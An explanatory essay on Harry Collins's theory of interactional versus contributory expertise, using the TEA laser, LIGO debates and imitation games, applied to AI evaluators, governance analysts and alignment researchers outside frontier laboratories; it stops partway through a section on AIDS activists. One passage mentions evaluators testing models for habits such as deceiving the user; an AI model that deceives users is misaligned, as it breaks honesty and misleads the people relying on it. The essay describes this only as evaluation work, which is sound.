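# Interactional and contributory expertise for researchers outside frontier AI laboratories

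## Talking competently about a practice and being able to do it

In the sociology of science, contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, acquired by taking part in it. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language, good enough for sound technical judgement, acquired by long conversation with its practitioners. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, coined the second term in the late 1990s, when he found he could hold technical conversations with physicists about research he had no part in. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) brought both terms into print, and Collins has kept revising the definitions with various co-authors since.

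The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, known as frontier laboratories, train the most capable models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many of the people who test these models, advise governments about them or study how to make them safe work elsewhere and have never trained a model on that scale. Most of them are in the wrong place to learn to do what laboratory staff do. But if their work requires only that they follow and judge what the staff do, talking with the staff might be enough, provided they can get that access.

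### Tennis as an example

A good tennis player returning a fast serve starts to move before the ball lands, but could not write instructions that would let a beginner do the same. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have not written it down, often cannot, and pass it on through shared practice or talk. The player has contributory expertise in tennis because they can play it.

A tennis coach may never have played at the level of the players she coaches. But after twenty years of talking with players, she can explain why a second serve keeps failing or whether a change of grip is worth a month of poor results, and the players recognise her advice as sound. She has interactional expertise, even though she cannot return their serves. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call someone in her position a special interactional expert, and include high-level journalists and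 sociologists of science in the same category. They added "special" because contributory experts, such as the players, can also talk competently about their practice and so are interactional experts too.

In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) imagines an extreme version of the example, in which a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth spends years in intensive discussion with tennis players. He claims that this person could in principle understand the game as well as someone who had played it all their life. Collins calls this conjecture the strong interactional hypothesis, and he has already narrowed it because a condition present from birth may affect how the brain develops. The example of the coach requires only the weaker claim that a person can learn enough through talk to make sound judgements.

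Scholars disagree about how fluent a person must be. In 2002 Collins and Evans asked only for enough expertise to "interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis", wording they later disowned as too loose. Two other scholars, Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy, preferred it. They argued in the University of Waterloo's *Interactional Expertise* that the stricter version risks excluding the people whose knowledge the concept was supposed to legitimise, and that failing to sound like a traditional expert can be an asset. Collins and Evans answered with the example of parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. Those parents had strong views and a great deal at stake, but no grasp of how vaccine researchers argued, and a definition that admitted everyone with an engaging opinion would exclude no one. The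 strict reading seems safer for judging a laboratory's technical claims, because someone who merely talks well about a field is unlikely to notice when its practitioners gloss over a difficulty.

### Why reading and coursework fall short

Reading is the obvious substitute for conversation, but a reader may know a great deal and still be unable to tell which papers the specialists ignore. Collins and Evans rank kinds of knowledge in what they call a periodic table of expertises. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their book on the subject, gives the lowest level as "beer-mat expertise", which is enough for a pub quiz. Far above that is what Collins calls primary source knowledge, which an educated outsider gets by persevering with the professional journals. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published an article linking his old, discredited sightings of gravitational waves to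 bursts of gamma rays. A newcomer working through the literature would have had no means of knowing that, as Collins and Evans report, gravitational-wave physicists paid the paper no attention.

Papers also leave things out. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful teams had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned the people who built it or hired someone who had been there.

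In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one cause of the failures. A newcomer working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser did not fire. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

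Even people who already had working lasers did not always know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

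This study covered one device in a dozen laboratories, and Collins allowed that somebody might yet build the device from published sources alone. Some of the omissions were also deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and a scientist elsewhere admitted to answering visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. Deliberate and unwitting omissions look alike from outside, and either may be a fact that fits in one sentence, such as the permissible length of a wire. A laboratory can disclose a fact it is holding back, but not one whose importance nobody there has noticed. An outsider learns that second kind of fact, if at all, by standing next to the apparatus or talking at length with people who do.

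Collins and Evans argue that taking a course does not give someone interactional expertise in frontier research. Answering a critic who had treated classroom learning as a source of this expertise, they replied that a teaching assistant has expertise in science as taught in classrooms, which is a different field. They prefer to measure interactional expertise by time spent immersed in specialists' conversations. Their examples range from a blind person's lifetime among the sighted, to Collins's ten years among physicists, to the one or two years of an ordinary fieldworker. They acknowledge that this expertise comes in degrees. Someone with a year's immersion should ask which questions they could not answer, and whether those gaps undermine the claims they want to make.

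### The separation principle

Collins and Evans use the separation principle to explain how someone can learn about a practice through talk alone. The principle distinguishes what a community needs from what one of its members needs. A community needs both practice and language to form its understanding. Nobody could have invented the vocabulary of tennis without playing tennis, and if a club's members only talked about it, their talk would soon stop describing the real game. But once players have made the language, an individual can acquire the understanding through the language alone.

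The argument depends on Collins and Evans's view that speaking a specialist language is itself a skill full of tacit knowledge. A fluent speaker knows when to doubt a result, what can be left unsaid, and which objections are serious and which are a beginner's. People learn these things by spending time among speakers, as children learn their native language. On this view, even a good textbook couldn't replace the coach's twenty years, because explicit statements can't capture everything a speaker knows.

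Collins also argues from the division of labour. Each physicist who helps to detect gravitational waves learns only one or two of the jobs involved, and coordinates by talking with colleagues whose work they have never done. So nearly all of any specialist's understanding of the wider field is already interactional, and an outsider who has learned the language lacks perhaps one practical skill that a given insider has. Imitation games, experiments in which a judge questions a member of a group and a non-member and tries to tell them apart, give the idea some support.

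Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise is parasitic, meaning that a person's command of a field's language would fade or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. They say that this still needs testing. If they are right, someone who left a fast-moving field a few years ago will eventually lose their fluency, and so will someone who once spent a good year visiting.

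### Four ways of contributing

Which expertise a particular job needs is a separate question from how people acquire expertise. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) tried to list every way experts and citizens can contribute to a public decision about technology, keeping the technical questions apart from the political ones. Four of their terms are relevant to researchers outside frontier AI laboratories.

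Target expertise is the set of technical skills that a given decision or question calls for, and it changes with how people frame the question. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout settled on the sheep pastures of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists treated this as a problem about the half-lives of isotopes and their interaction with soil and vegetation, and the local farmers appeared to have nothing to add. But it was also a problem about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, and the farmers were experts on that because they knew how the animals and the rainwater behaved on those hills. Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts without certificates. Two groups can combine their knowledge if just one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. Here the scientists had the duty to acquire it, which they neglected, and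 the farmers did not have to learn to talk like radiation scientists. In *Virtual diversity* (2024), Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo propose that learning the language of relevant outsiders become a norm of science.

A reviewer in American Scientist objected that this way of thinking works when one specialty is unquestionably relevant, but much less well when several specialties and go-betweens compete. The safety of an AI model is clearly the second kind of case. Whether a model could help someone make a pathogen depends on machine learning, laboratory biology and how attackers behave, and people may disagree about which expertise is needed before they disagree about the answer.

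Referred expertise is expertise gained in one field and applied in another. Collins and Evans named it after referred pain, such as pain felt in the leg because of a back injury. Their first example was the managers of large physics projects, who could not do the work they supervised but knew what such work involves because they had done comparable work in a neighbouring science. Collins and colleagues later added that a high-energy physicist who wants to apply technical knowledge to gravitational-wave detection must first acquire interactional expertise in that field. A feel for scientists as people can be applied without it. For example, an experienced manager knows how far to discount a scientist's claim that every rival approach is hopeless and his own is ready to go.

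Deliverables are specialist services that can be supplied without understanding the field they serve. The supplier solves equations, analyses data or compiles a literature review, and the specialists who ordered the work are responsible for fitting it into their own. The supplier can follow a formula without knowing what it is for. An outside firm that puts a fixed list of questions to an AI model and returns the scores is supplying a deliverable. If the firm also says what the scores imply about the model's safety, it needs to understand much more, although its contract and job titles may stay the same.

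Domain-specific discrimination is the ability, learned inside a field, to tell which people, papers and results its members take seriously. Gravitational-wave physicists judging a colleague's experiment drew on past working partnerships, earlier failures, inside information, the colleague's style of presenting results, the prestige of the university and nationality. Collins and colleagues describe this as turning a social judgement into a technical one. Such judgements can go wrong, but specialists face more claims than they can check by experiment, and they need some way to close disputes.

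Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) apply the point to AI models in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They argue that knowing what not to read is community knowledge, which scientists build up through extended face-to-face contact that language models have not had. The group gave two customised versions of ChatGPT ten papers each from viXra, an archive of fringe science, and told them to treat the papers as authoritative. Physicists marked most of the resulting answers at or near zero out of ten, though the answers were fluent. This falls short of proving the general claim, because the models were following instructions. The unmodified ChatGPT of the time, GPT-5.1, scored between six and ten on the questions about the fine-structure constant, one of the two subjects tested. A chatbot can evidently pass on the mainstream view of a settled subject. It may not be able to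 tell an outsider what the staff of an AI company privately think of last month's result, since much of that talk never reaches print.

### Fields inside fields

In what Collins calls the fractal model, every field contains smaller fields with the same structure, so the single practice per field assumed so far is a simplification. English speakers include scientists, scientists include physicists, and physicists include the people who detect gravitational waves. Some of those people build the instruments, and some of the builders design the suspensions that hold the mirrors. Each level has its own language and tacit knowledge. A designer of mirror suspensions is a contributory expert in suspensions but only an interactional expert in most of the rest of the project.

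Expertise is also divided inside an AI company. One engineer prepares the text from which a model first learns, another designs the rewards that shape its later behaviour, and a third builds the tests. None of them does all the work of training a frontier model, and each relies on conversation for most of what the others know. An outsider who builds tests for a living may therefore have as much contributory expertise in testing as anyone at the company, but only interactional expertise, or not even that, in the other two areas. Whether outside researchers have contributory expertise in AI has to be asked separately for each part of the work.

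The model also sharpens a difficulty that Collins and colleagues have never resolved. Peer reviewers and members of scientific committees are mainly interactional experts. Collins observes that reviewers have rarely practised what they review, and that committees settle technical questions by talking, without doing experiments or calculations. Yet both contribute to science, by stopping bad papers and deciding which instruments get built. Collins and colleagues concede that they do not know how to classify such people, or literary critics, but regard the matter as an irritation for philosophers with no serious practical consequences. In 2024, Collins and colleagues returned to the problem and called the boundary between interactional and contributory expertise fuzzy, especially for practices carried out in language.

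Interactional and contributory expertise are harder to separate in AI, because much of what outsiders produce is review, such as a report on a company's tests, a comment on a draft law, or a critique of a paper. If judging counts as doing, then a good reviewer of safety tests already has contributory expertise in reviewing, and the distinction becomes much less useful. It is more useful if one asks whether the person could have made each judgement without ever having done the thing judged. The answer is probably yes for some judgements about AI models, but it is much less clear for others, such as whether a tester tried hard enough to make a model succeed.

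### The researchers outside

An outside researcher here is an evaluator, governance analyst or academic alignment researcher who is not on the staff of a frontier laboratory. The three groups do quite different work.

Evaluators test models, before or after release, for abilities such as breaking into computer systems and for habits such as deceiving the user. Much of the craft is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test by choosing the instructions, supplying the right tools, and sometimes training the model further. A model may perform poorly because it lacks an ability or because the tester did not bring it out. Some evaluators also check the tests that companies have run on their own models.

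Governance analysts work in think tanks, universities, advocacy groups and government, where they propose and criticise laws, technical standards and AI companies' own safety policies. Few of them run experiments, but they have to decide which measurable property of a model a rule should refer to, and judge whether companies could satisfy the rule without becoming any safer.

Academic alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to detect when they don't. They run their own experiments, usually on models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, or on commercial models they pay to access like other customers. They are full practitioners within the range of experiments they can afford.

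All three groups include partial insiders, people who are not employees but have some of an employee's access, information or influence. For example, a company may let an evaluator try a model before release, or show a reviewer an internal document under a confidentiality agreement.

Frontier laboratories publish papers and usually accompany a major model with a long document about its tests and risks, but they withhold much else. They seldom describe their training data in detail, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. They describe their training methods only in outline, which makes it hard to trace an odd behavior to the step that produced it. They run internal models that the public has not seen, so outsiders may be studying an older system. They also rarely report failed experiments, although knowing what did not work is a good part of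 what makes an experienced colleague worth talking to. The reasons for this secrecy include competition and security, and some of it is surely justified. It leaves outsiders without facts as well as practice, and from outside it is easy to mistake one lack for the other, as happened with the laser.

Interactional expertise does not by itself give someone the right to decide, as Collins and Evans point out. An evaluator who understands a model well may have no power to delay its release. When outsiders reach a wrong conclusion about a frontier model, or none at all, they may have lacked a skill, missed the conversations in which laboratory staff interpret results, or been denied a fact by the company. They may also have known enough but lacked the authority to act. More training would help with a missing skill but not with a lack of authority. Which kind of expertise do evaluators, governance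 analysts and academic alignment researchers need, and how can they get it from companies that do not employ them?

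## Harry Collins among the gravitational-wave physicists

Collins's belief that people can gain interactional expertise through talk alone comes largely from his time among the physicists who look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that stretch and squeeze distances as they pass. He first encountered the field in 1972 as a doctoral student, when physicists were arguing over whether Joseph Weber had detected the waves with his metal bars. He conducted eight interviews that year and 14 more in 1975 and 1976.

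Collins's contact with the physicists became much closer from the mid-1990s. Collins (2016) recalls in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that he travelled to nearly all their conferences and workshops. For about a decade he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner, although he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

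### An argument about noise

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build two gravitational-wave detectors. Each detector is an interferometer, which splits a laser beam between two arms at right angles, reflects the light from mirrors at the far ends, and compares the returning beams to find out whether one arm has changed length relative to the other. The arms are 4 kilometres long, but the changes are smaller than the nucleus of an atom, so almost any disturbance of the mirrors or the light, which physicists call noise, can hide a signal.

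LIGO scientists had already studied noise in a prototype with arms 40 metres long. One of them, Bob Spero, had become disaffected with the project and thought the team did not yet understand noise well enough to build the big machines with confidence. Collins took up Spero's case, and Collins and Evans later published part of the transcript.

Barish replied with an argument about scale. A gravitational wave changes a length in proportion to that length. If the strength of the wave is *h*, an arm of length *L* changes by

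Δ*L* = *hL*

so the same wave moves the mirrors a hundred times as far in a 4,000-metre arm as in a 40-metre one. The prototype could already register a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. If LIGO's builders did equally well over the longer distance, they would gain a factor of a hundred, which in Barish's round figures took them to the 10⁻²¹ they were aiming for. The prototype had therefore already reached the noise level that LIGO required, and no unknown source of noise could be large enough to matter. He allowed that the figures might be out by a factor of two, but not by a factor of 20. The rest was engineering.

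This looks decisive. Collins stops the transcript here and asks his readers to work out what he said next. If they can, he tells them, his long stay among the physicists may not have been necessary.

Collins asked what configuration the prototype had run in, and whether it had used power recycling. In power recycling, an extra mirror returns escaping light to the interferometer, so that more light circulates. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO would need power recycling if all it needed was the extra length. Barish answered that the reason was shot noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and random variation in their number blurs the measurement. More light makes the variation relatively smaller, and a 4-kilometre instrument takes more light to fill.

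Barish's answer was correct, but it meant that LIGO would run in a configuration the prototype had not fully explored. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish. Collins then asked whether power recycling could introduce noise that was missing from the prototype's results. Barish agreed, but he called this technical noise, which depends on how well people handle the light, as opposed to fundamental noise, which no amount of careful work would remove. Technical noise was boring and hard work, and the prototype team had not been very good at dealing with it. Collins pointed out that Barish's predecessor, Robbie Vogt, had reported unexpected noise every time the team changed the configuration. Barish said that this was technical noise too.

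To reason as Collins did, a reader would have to know that LIGO was going to use power recycling and that the prototype's figures came from a run without it. A persistent reader might find both of these simple facts in print. But they would also have to suspect that a new configuration can bring new noise, or they would have no reason to connect the two facts. Nothing in Barish's argument suggested this, because he talked only about length. The reasoning requires no mathematics, but it does require some familiarity with what people in the project worried about.

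Collins relied on Spero and Vogt in forming the objection. Much of what he did was take one insider's doubts to another and see where they applied. That is a smaller achievement than discovering a flaw himself, but it would be valuable in someone reviewing a company's claims about its own product.

It is less clear that he won. Barish conceded that new noise might appear but not that it would matter, and Collins had no way of finding out whether it would. Noise did not stop LIGO from making the first detection of gravitational waves in September 2015, after an upgrade, but this does not prove that Barish knew enough in 2000. On another occasion Collins tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself. This led to another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided". He seems to have done better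 with questions that some physicists were already asking.

### The imitation game

A single argument is weak evidence of expertise when one of the people in it chose and annotated it. Collins and Evans wanted a test that other people could judge, so they adapted one from Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing described a parlour game in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman, one of whom pretends to be the other sex. He proposed replacing the pretender with a computer. Collins and Evans went back to a human pretender, but used other pairs of groups instead of men and women.

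In their version, the judge belongs to the group under study and writes the questions. Another member answers naturally, while an outsider answers as if he or she belonged. The judge, or a panel who read the exchange afterwards, then tries to identify the outsider. This should be difficult if the outsider has learned the group's way of talking.

The score, called the identification ratio, is

(right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

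where "don't know" counts as a guess that is neither right nor wrong. A ratio of 1 means that the judges caught the pretender every time, and a ratio near 0 means that they did no better than chance.

Collins, Evans, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall described the first such experiments in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). They tested colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, so they ought to pass as people with normal colour vision. People with normal colour vision ought to do badly at pretending to be colour-blind, because most have spent little time listening to the colour-blind. People with perfect pitch live among people without it, so they should be better at pretending to lack it than others are at pretending to have it. Collins and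 Evans later ran the same comparison with blind and sighted people.

Collins's lecture slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give the following identification ratios.

| Minority group | Minority pretends to be majority | Majority pretends to be minority |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind people | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| People with perfect pitch | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Blind people | 0.13 | 0.86 |

All three results matched the researchers' predictions. The differences were larger than chance would easily explain, and were largest for perfect pitch and blindness. Judges nearly always caught sighted people pretending to be blind, even though sighted people can shut their eyes whenever they like.

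The experiment with the blind is the most demanding of the three. Collins and Evans (2016) explain in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that the participants had lost their sight in their early years, and that the judges knew this and were told to ask only about adult life. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind respondent answered that players are often badly placed to judge because they are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge would probably miss a gap as small as a millimetre.

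Four more judges read this exchange along with some questions about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball. Two suspected the blind man, one because of his answer about the flight of the ball. The other two were inclined to suspect the sighted respondent. One of them thought the blind man's information about Hawk-Eye was too specific to have come from audio news.

Ribeiro, who had helped to test the idea, later criticised it. He and Francisco Lima argued that the ratios measure the judges' skill as well as the pretenders'. For example, colour-blind people know that others wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can use a question about traffic lights as a trap, which a judge with normal colour vision cannot do. Collins and Evans accepted that judges matter, but replied that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers. Their reply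 is fair, but the gap between 0.13 and 0.86 is still hard to interpret, because part of it may come from blind judges asking better questions than sighted ones.

### Collins poses as a physicist

Collins took the test himself, and Jim Giles reported the result in Nature in July 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions by email, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine more physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The formula above gives a ratio of −2/9, or about −0.22.

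The questions required reasoning about physics in words. One asked whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on an interferometer whose mirrors carried opposite electric charges. One answer was that a radio wave could only mimic the effect, since it does not change the shape of spacetime. The other was that a typical radio wave would produce half the signal, because it would change the length of only one arm, whereas a typical gravitational wave would change both in opposite directions.

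UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) described Collins as having "fooled" the panel. Collins objects to the suggestion of a hoax, saying he was showing what he actually understood.

Collins and Evans set out the test's strict limits in *Expertise Revisited I*. They banned mathematical and algebraic questions, as well as personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate or what he wore. They edited the answers to remove obvious marks of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. Collins had also been deeply immersed in the field for nearly a decade.

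The ban on mathematics has attracted the most criticism. The reviewer for Physics World thought that a single mathematical problem would have exposed Collins as the sociologist. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists do no mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers, and that many of them hardly need it. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. Both points can be right, because the test imitated a technical conversation fairly but did not show whether Collins could have checked a calculation on which the conversation depended.

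In 2015 Collins ran a more elaborate version of the exercise. He had attended only about one meeting a year for the previous three or four years, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers received all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32 per person.

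| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the other scientists. One of the astronomers had attended seminars on gravitational waves for years and had read papers on the subject for review committees, but apparently that was not enough to earn a similar rating. The social scientists who were new to the subject gave everyone much the same mark, so they could not have picked out the experts. An official with no background in machine learning would probably have similar trouble judging between two conflicting reports about an AI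 model.

Collins later asked two physicists at a university with little gravitational-wave research to mark the same answers. One gave everyone nearly equal marks. The other gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and Collins only 19, hardly more than the astronomers and the social scientists. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether something in his style had given him away. With so few markers and only one person under test, the earlier two-point gap between him and the specialists is too small to make much of, but the six-point gap between him and the astronomers is more impressive.

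The rerun also showed how his expertise had become dated. One question was why physicists might put a future detector underground. Collins wrote that it would escape small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air above, and he marked the physicists down for answering differently. His answer had been right a decade earlier. Since then, physicists had decided that the serious problem was changes in gravity caused by tiny seismic ripples in the ground, and that a detector would have to go much deeper to avoid them. Collins had missed this change because he was no longer among the physicists.

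Collins thought a short conversation would have corrected most errors of this sort. Losing track of the people was worse. When physicists began emailing one another about the possible first detection in September 2015, he saved 104 messages from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could read what the others wrote but often could not tell how seriously to take it, and he expected learning this to take years.

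### Objections from practice

The strong interactional hypothesis holds that no test of language alone could, in principle, distinguish someone who has learned a field only by talking from someone who does the work. This goes much further than the claim that one sociologist could talk well about one branch of physics. Collins illustrated the hypothesis with a person who learns tennis entirely through discussion.

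The idea grew out of a dispute over the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that a computer could not have human-like intelligence without a body. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that a person could learn a language without an ordinary body. He still thought that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody knew how to bring one up in a society.

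In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger argued that Collins had misread cases like Madeleine's. She did have a body, with a front and a back, and people may need one to acquire language. Selinger challenged Collins to show how something without a body could become fluent. Collins conceded that he had proved less than he had thought about the irrelevance of the body. But he maintained that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body, and that researchers would do better to ask how far a person can extrapolate from limited experience. Dreyfus thought that both men had a point, but that Collins still overlooked a person's need for bodily engagement to understand something fully.

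This reflects a deeper disagreement about whether people become experts by practising, as Dreyfus thought, or by joining a community, as Collins thinks. Collins (2008) suggests in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* that the dispute may depend on how much of a body someone needs to become part of a society. Collins and Evans also trace Dreyfus's position to the philosopher Samuel Todes, who deliberately set aside people's experience of one another to simplify his study of the body. In Collins and Evans's view, this leaves out the main way anyone learns anything.

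For most technical fields, Collins's question about extrapolation is more useful than whether Madeleine had enough of a body, since everyone involved in those fields has a body. An alignment researcher who has trained small models has a lot of experience to extrapolate from when a laboratory's staff describe training a large one. But the large model may behave differently in ways that nobody would guess from the small ones, as LIGO might have done with power recycling.

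Ribeiro's objection is closer to this problem. He had studied how people learn on the job, including novices in mining and translators in technical settings, and he distinguished three kinds of immersion. People may only talk with practitioners, may also be near enough to see the work (which he called physical contiguity), or may do the work themselves. He and Lima argued that the kind of immersion determines how well someone understands a practice. The trainees they studied found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Ribeiro and Lima also pointed out that Collins had spent years visiting detectors, so even he had not learned by talk alone, and they maintained that nobody had produced an example of someone who had.

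Collins and Evans replied that Ribeiro and Lima had confused what is efficient with what is necessary. They accepted that seeing the work helps, and thought a sociologist would be a fool to refuse a chance to join in. But the training courses that Ribeiro and Lima described had never been meant to make people fluent through talk alone, so the trainees' limited understanding did not show that talk would have failed. People who spend more time near the work also hear more of the talk, which makes it hard to separate the effect of seeing one from the effect of hearing the other. Collins and Evans also cited blind people who had discussed a tennis line call convincingly without being able to watch one.

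Collins also doubted that his visits had taught him much physics. A visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes wrapped in yellow insulation and a control room full of screens. Collins admits he does not understand most of the screens. The visits brought him close to people he needed to talk to and gave them something to chat about.

Collins recalls one exception, at TAMA, a Japanese interferometer troubled by unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the beam tube. His host told him this could not be the cause, because knocking or shaking the tube did not affect the output. Later, Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, but changed his mind when Collins told him about the shaking. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself or only heard about it. He argues that it makes no difference,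 because Sanders certainly had not shaken it and was still convinced.

The story supports Collins up to a point. Once somebody had tried the experiment, words were enough to convey the result. But someone had to be standing by the tube to think of shaking it, and the British laser builders of the 1970s needed visits and telephone calls to find out which details to ask about. Ribeiro gives the better practical advice for an outsider who has one year, even if Collins is right that a person could in principle learn everything through conversation.

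No experiment so far has settled the larger question, and Collins and Evans acknowledge that it is hard to design one that would. If someone fails an imitation game, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that they had not talked to practitioners for long enough, while a critic can say that anyone who passes must have picked something up by watching or doing. To answer both objections, researchers would need one of the rare people who have had every opportunity to talk to practitioners but no other contact with the practice. Collins passed, but he had toured the detectors. The blind participants could not have watched tennis as adults, but they had once been able to see. Madeleine comes closest, but Sacks wrote about her for other reasons, and Collins and Evans do not consider him a reliable source on this question.

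They describe the hypothesis as a bold conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a claim worth making because people will try to refute it. They say they did not really believe it when they began testing blind people, and were surprised not to find the point where it failed. That result is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it falls far short of showing that an evaluator can learn everything relevant about a laboratory by talking with its staff.

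### Who has to answer for the decision

After recounting his argument with Barish, Collins denied that it gave him any claim to influence LIGO. Barish believed that no unknown fundamental noise remained to be found. He was going to act on that belief, and he would have to take responsibility if he was wrong. Collins could make difficulties for him in conversation, but, as he put it, "nothing turns on what I think". He allowed, for the sake of argument, that he had performed fairly well, but the two men were in different positions. Unlike an observer, who risks nothing by keeping every doubt open, scientists who have to build something cannot go on listing doubts indefinitely. They discount some of their uncertainties, often without spelling them out, and accept the chance of being wrong.

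Collins thought there might be an exception. He imagined that gravitational waves, combined with living near an overhead power line, caused cancer. In that case, physicists might have dismissed the evidence for strong waves too quickly for the public's purposes, even if they were right to stop spending research money on it. An outsider fluent in the field could draw attention to the doubts they had passed over. Collins and Evans would expect the physicists to describe the remaining uncertainty differently to the politicians who had to decide, but not to change their minds about the waves. They also insist that the outsider must be fluent, because concern for the public does not make up for a lack of understanding of the physics.

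The safety of an AI model looks more like the imaginary case than the real one, since people outside the company may bear the consequences of a mistake. That strengthens the argument for listening to competent outsiders and for telling governments which doubts a company's staff have accepted without resolving.

### Checking a claim to interactional expertise

Collins and Evans propose four questions for anyone who wants to justify a technical contribution by claiming interactional expertise. They do not require a formal imitation game, which few people will ever take in their subject. Most of their experiments compare groups and do not assess individuals, and they accept that most fieldworkers cannot reach the standard Collins met.

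1. Could the person pass an imitation game? If they cannot take a real one, they should imagine one under ideal conditions, restricted to the technical substance of the field. Most honest people will find gaps, which may or may not matter for their work. Collins's mistake about underground detectors would have mattered in a book about designing detectors, but his book was about how physicists confirm a detection.

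2. How much time has the person spent in conversation with the core group of specialists? Years spent among students, journalists or campaigners with an interest in the subject do not count.

3. Does the definition of expertise the person is using ever exclude anyone? Collins and Evans recommend trying it on the parents in the vaccine dispute, whom they feared that the wider definition favoured by Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) would admit.

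4. Does the person know, without a formal explanation, which publications the specialists find credible? An outsider can easily get this wrong, and so can software. When Collins and colleagues ran Weber's neglected 1996 paper through the automated screening of a physics preprint server in 2015, it passed without difficulty. As far as Collins could discover when he asked physicists about the paper, he was the only person who had read it.

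## AIDS activists who learned to argue with trial scientists

Many of the Americans who campaigned for AIDS treatments in the late 1980s had the disease. They learned to talk medicine because they wanted to change how researchers tested drugs, whereas Collins had learned to talk physics to describe physicists, with no wish to run their project. The activists got much of what they wanted, but scholars of expertise still disagree about how much of this was due to what they had learned.

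Doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981. By 1987 they had one approved drug against HIV, the virus that causes it. The drug, AZT, was toxic and did not cure the disease. Patients who wanted something newer could go to "buyers clubs", which imported unproven drugs and were of questionable legality, or join a clinical trial. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug or to a comparison group, which often receives a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

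The activists first attacked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, for being too slow. Epstein (1995) recounts in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* how they realized that faster approval was little use when there were so few drugs to approve. They then turned to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which ran the publicly funded trials.

### Learning the science backwards

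The activists who challenged the trials belonged mainly to committees of ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) and to Project Inform, a San Francisco organisation that educated patients about treatments. A few had relevant training, such as Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years and taught many newcomers in New York. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of the New York group, was more typical. He had studied German critical theory at Harvard and was writing scripts for a film company. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein understood almost nothing at her first meeting in San Francisco and went home with a stack of papers a foot high. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing.

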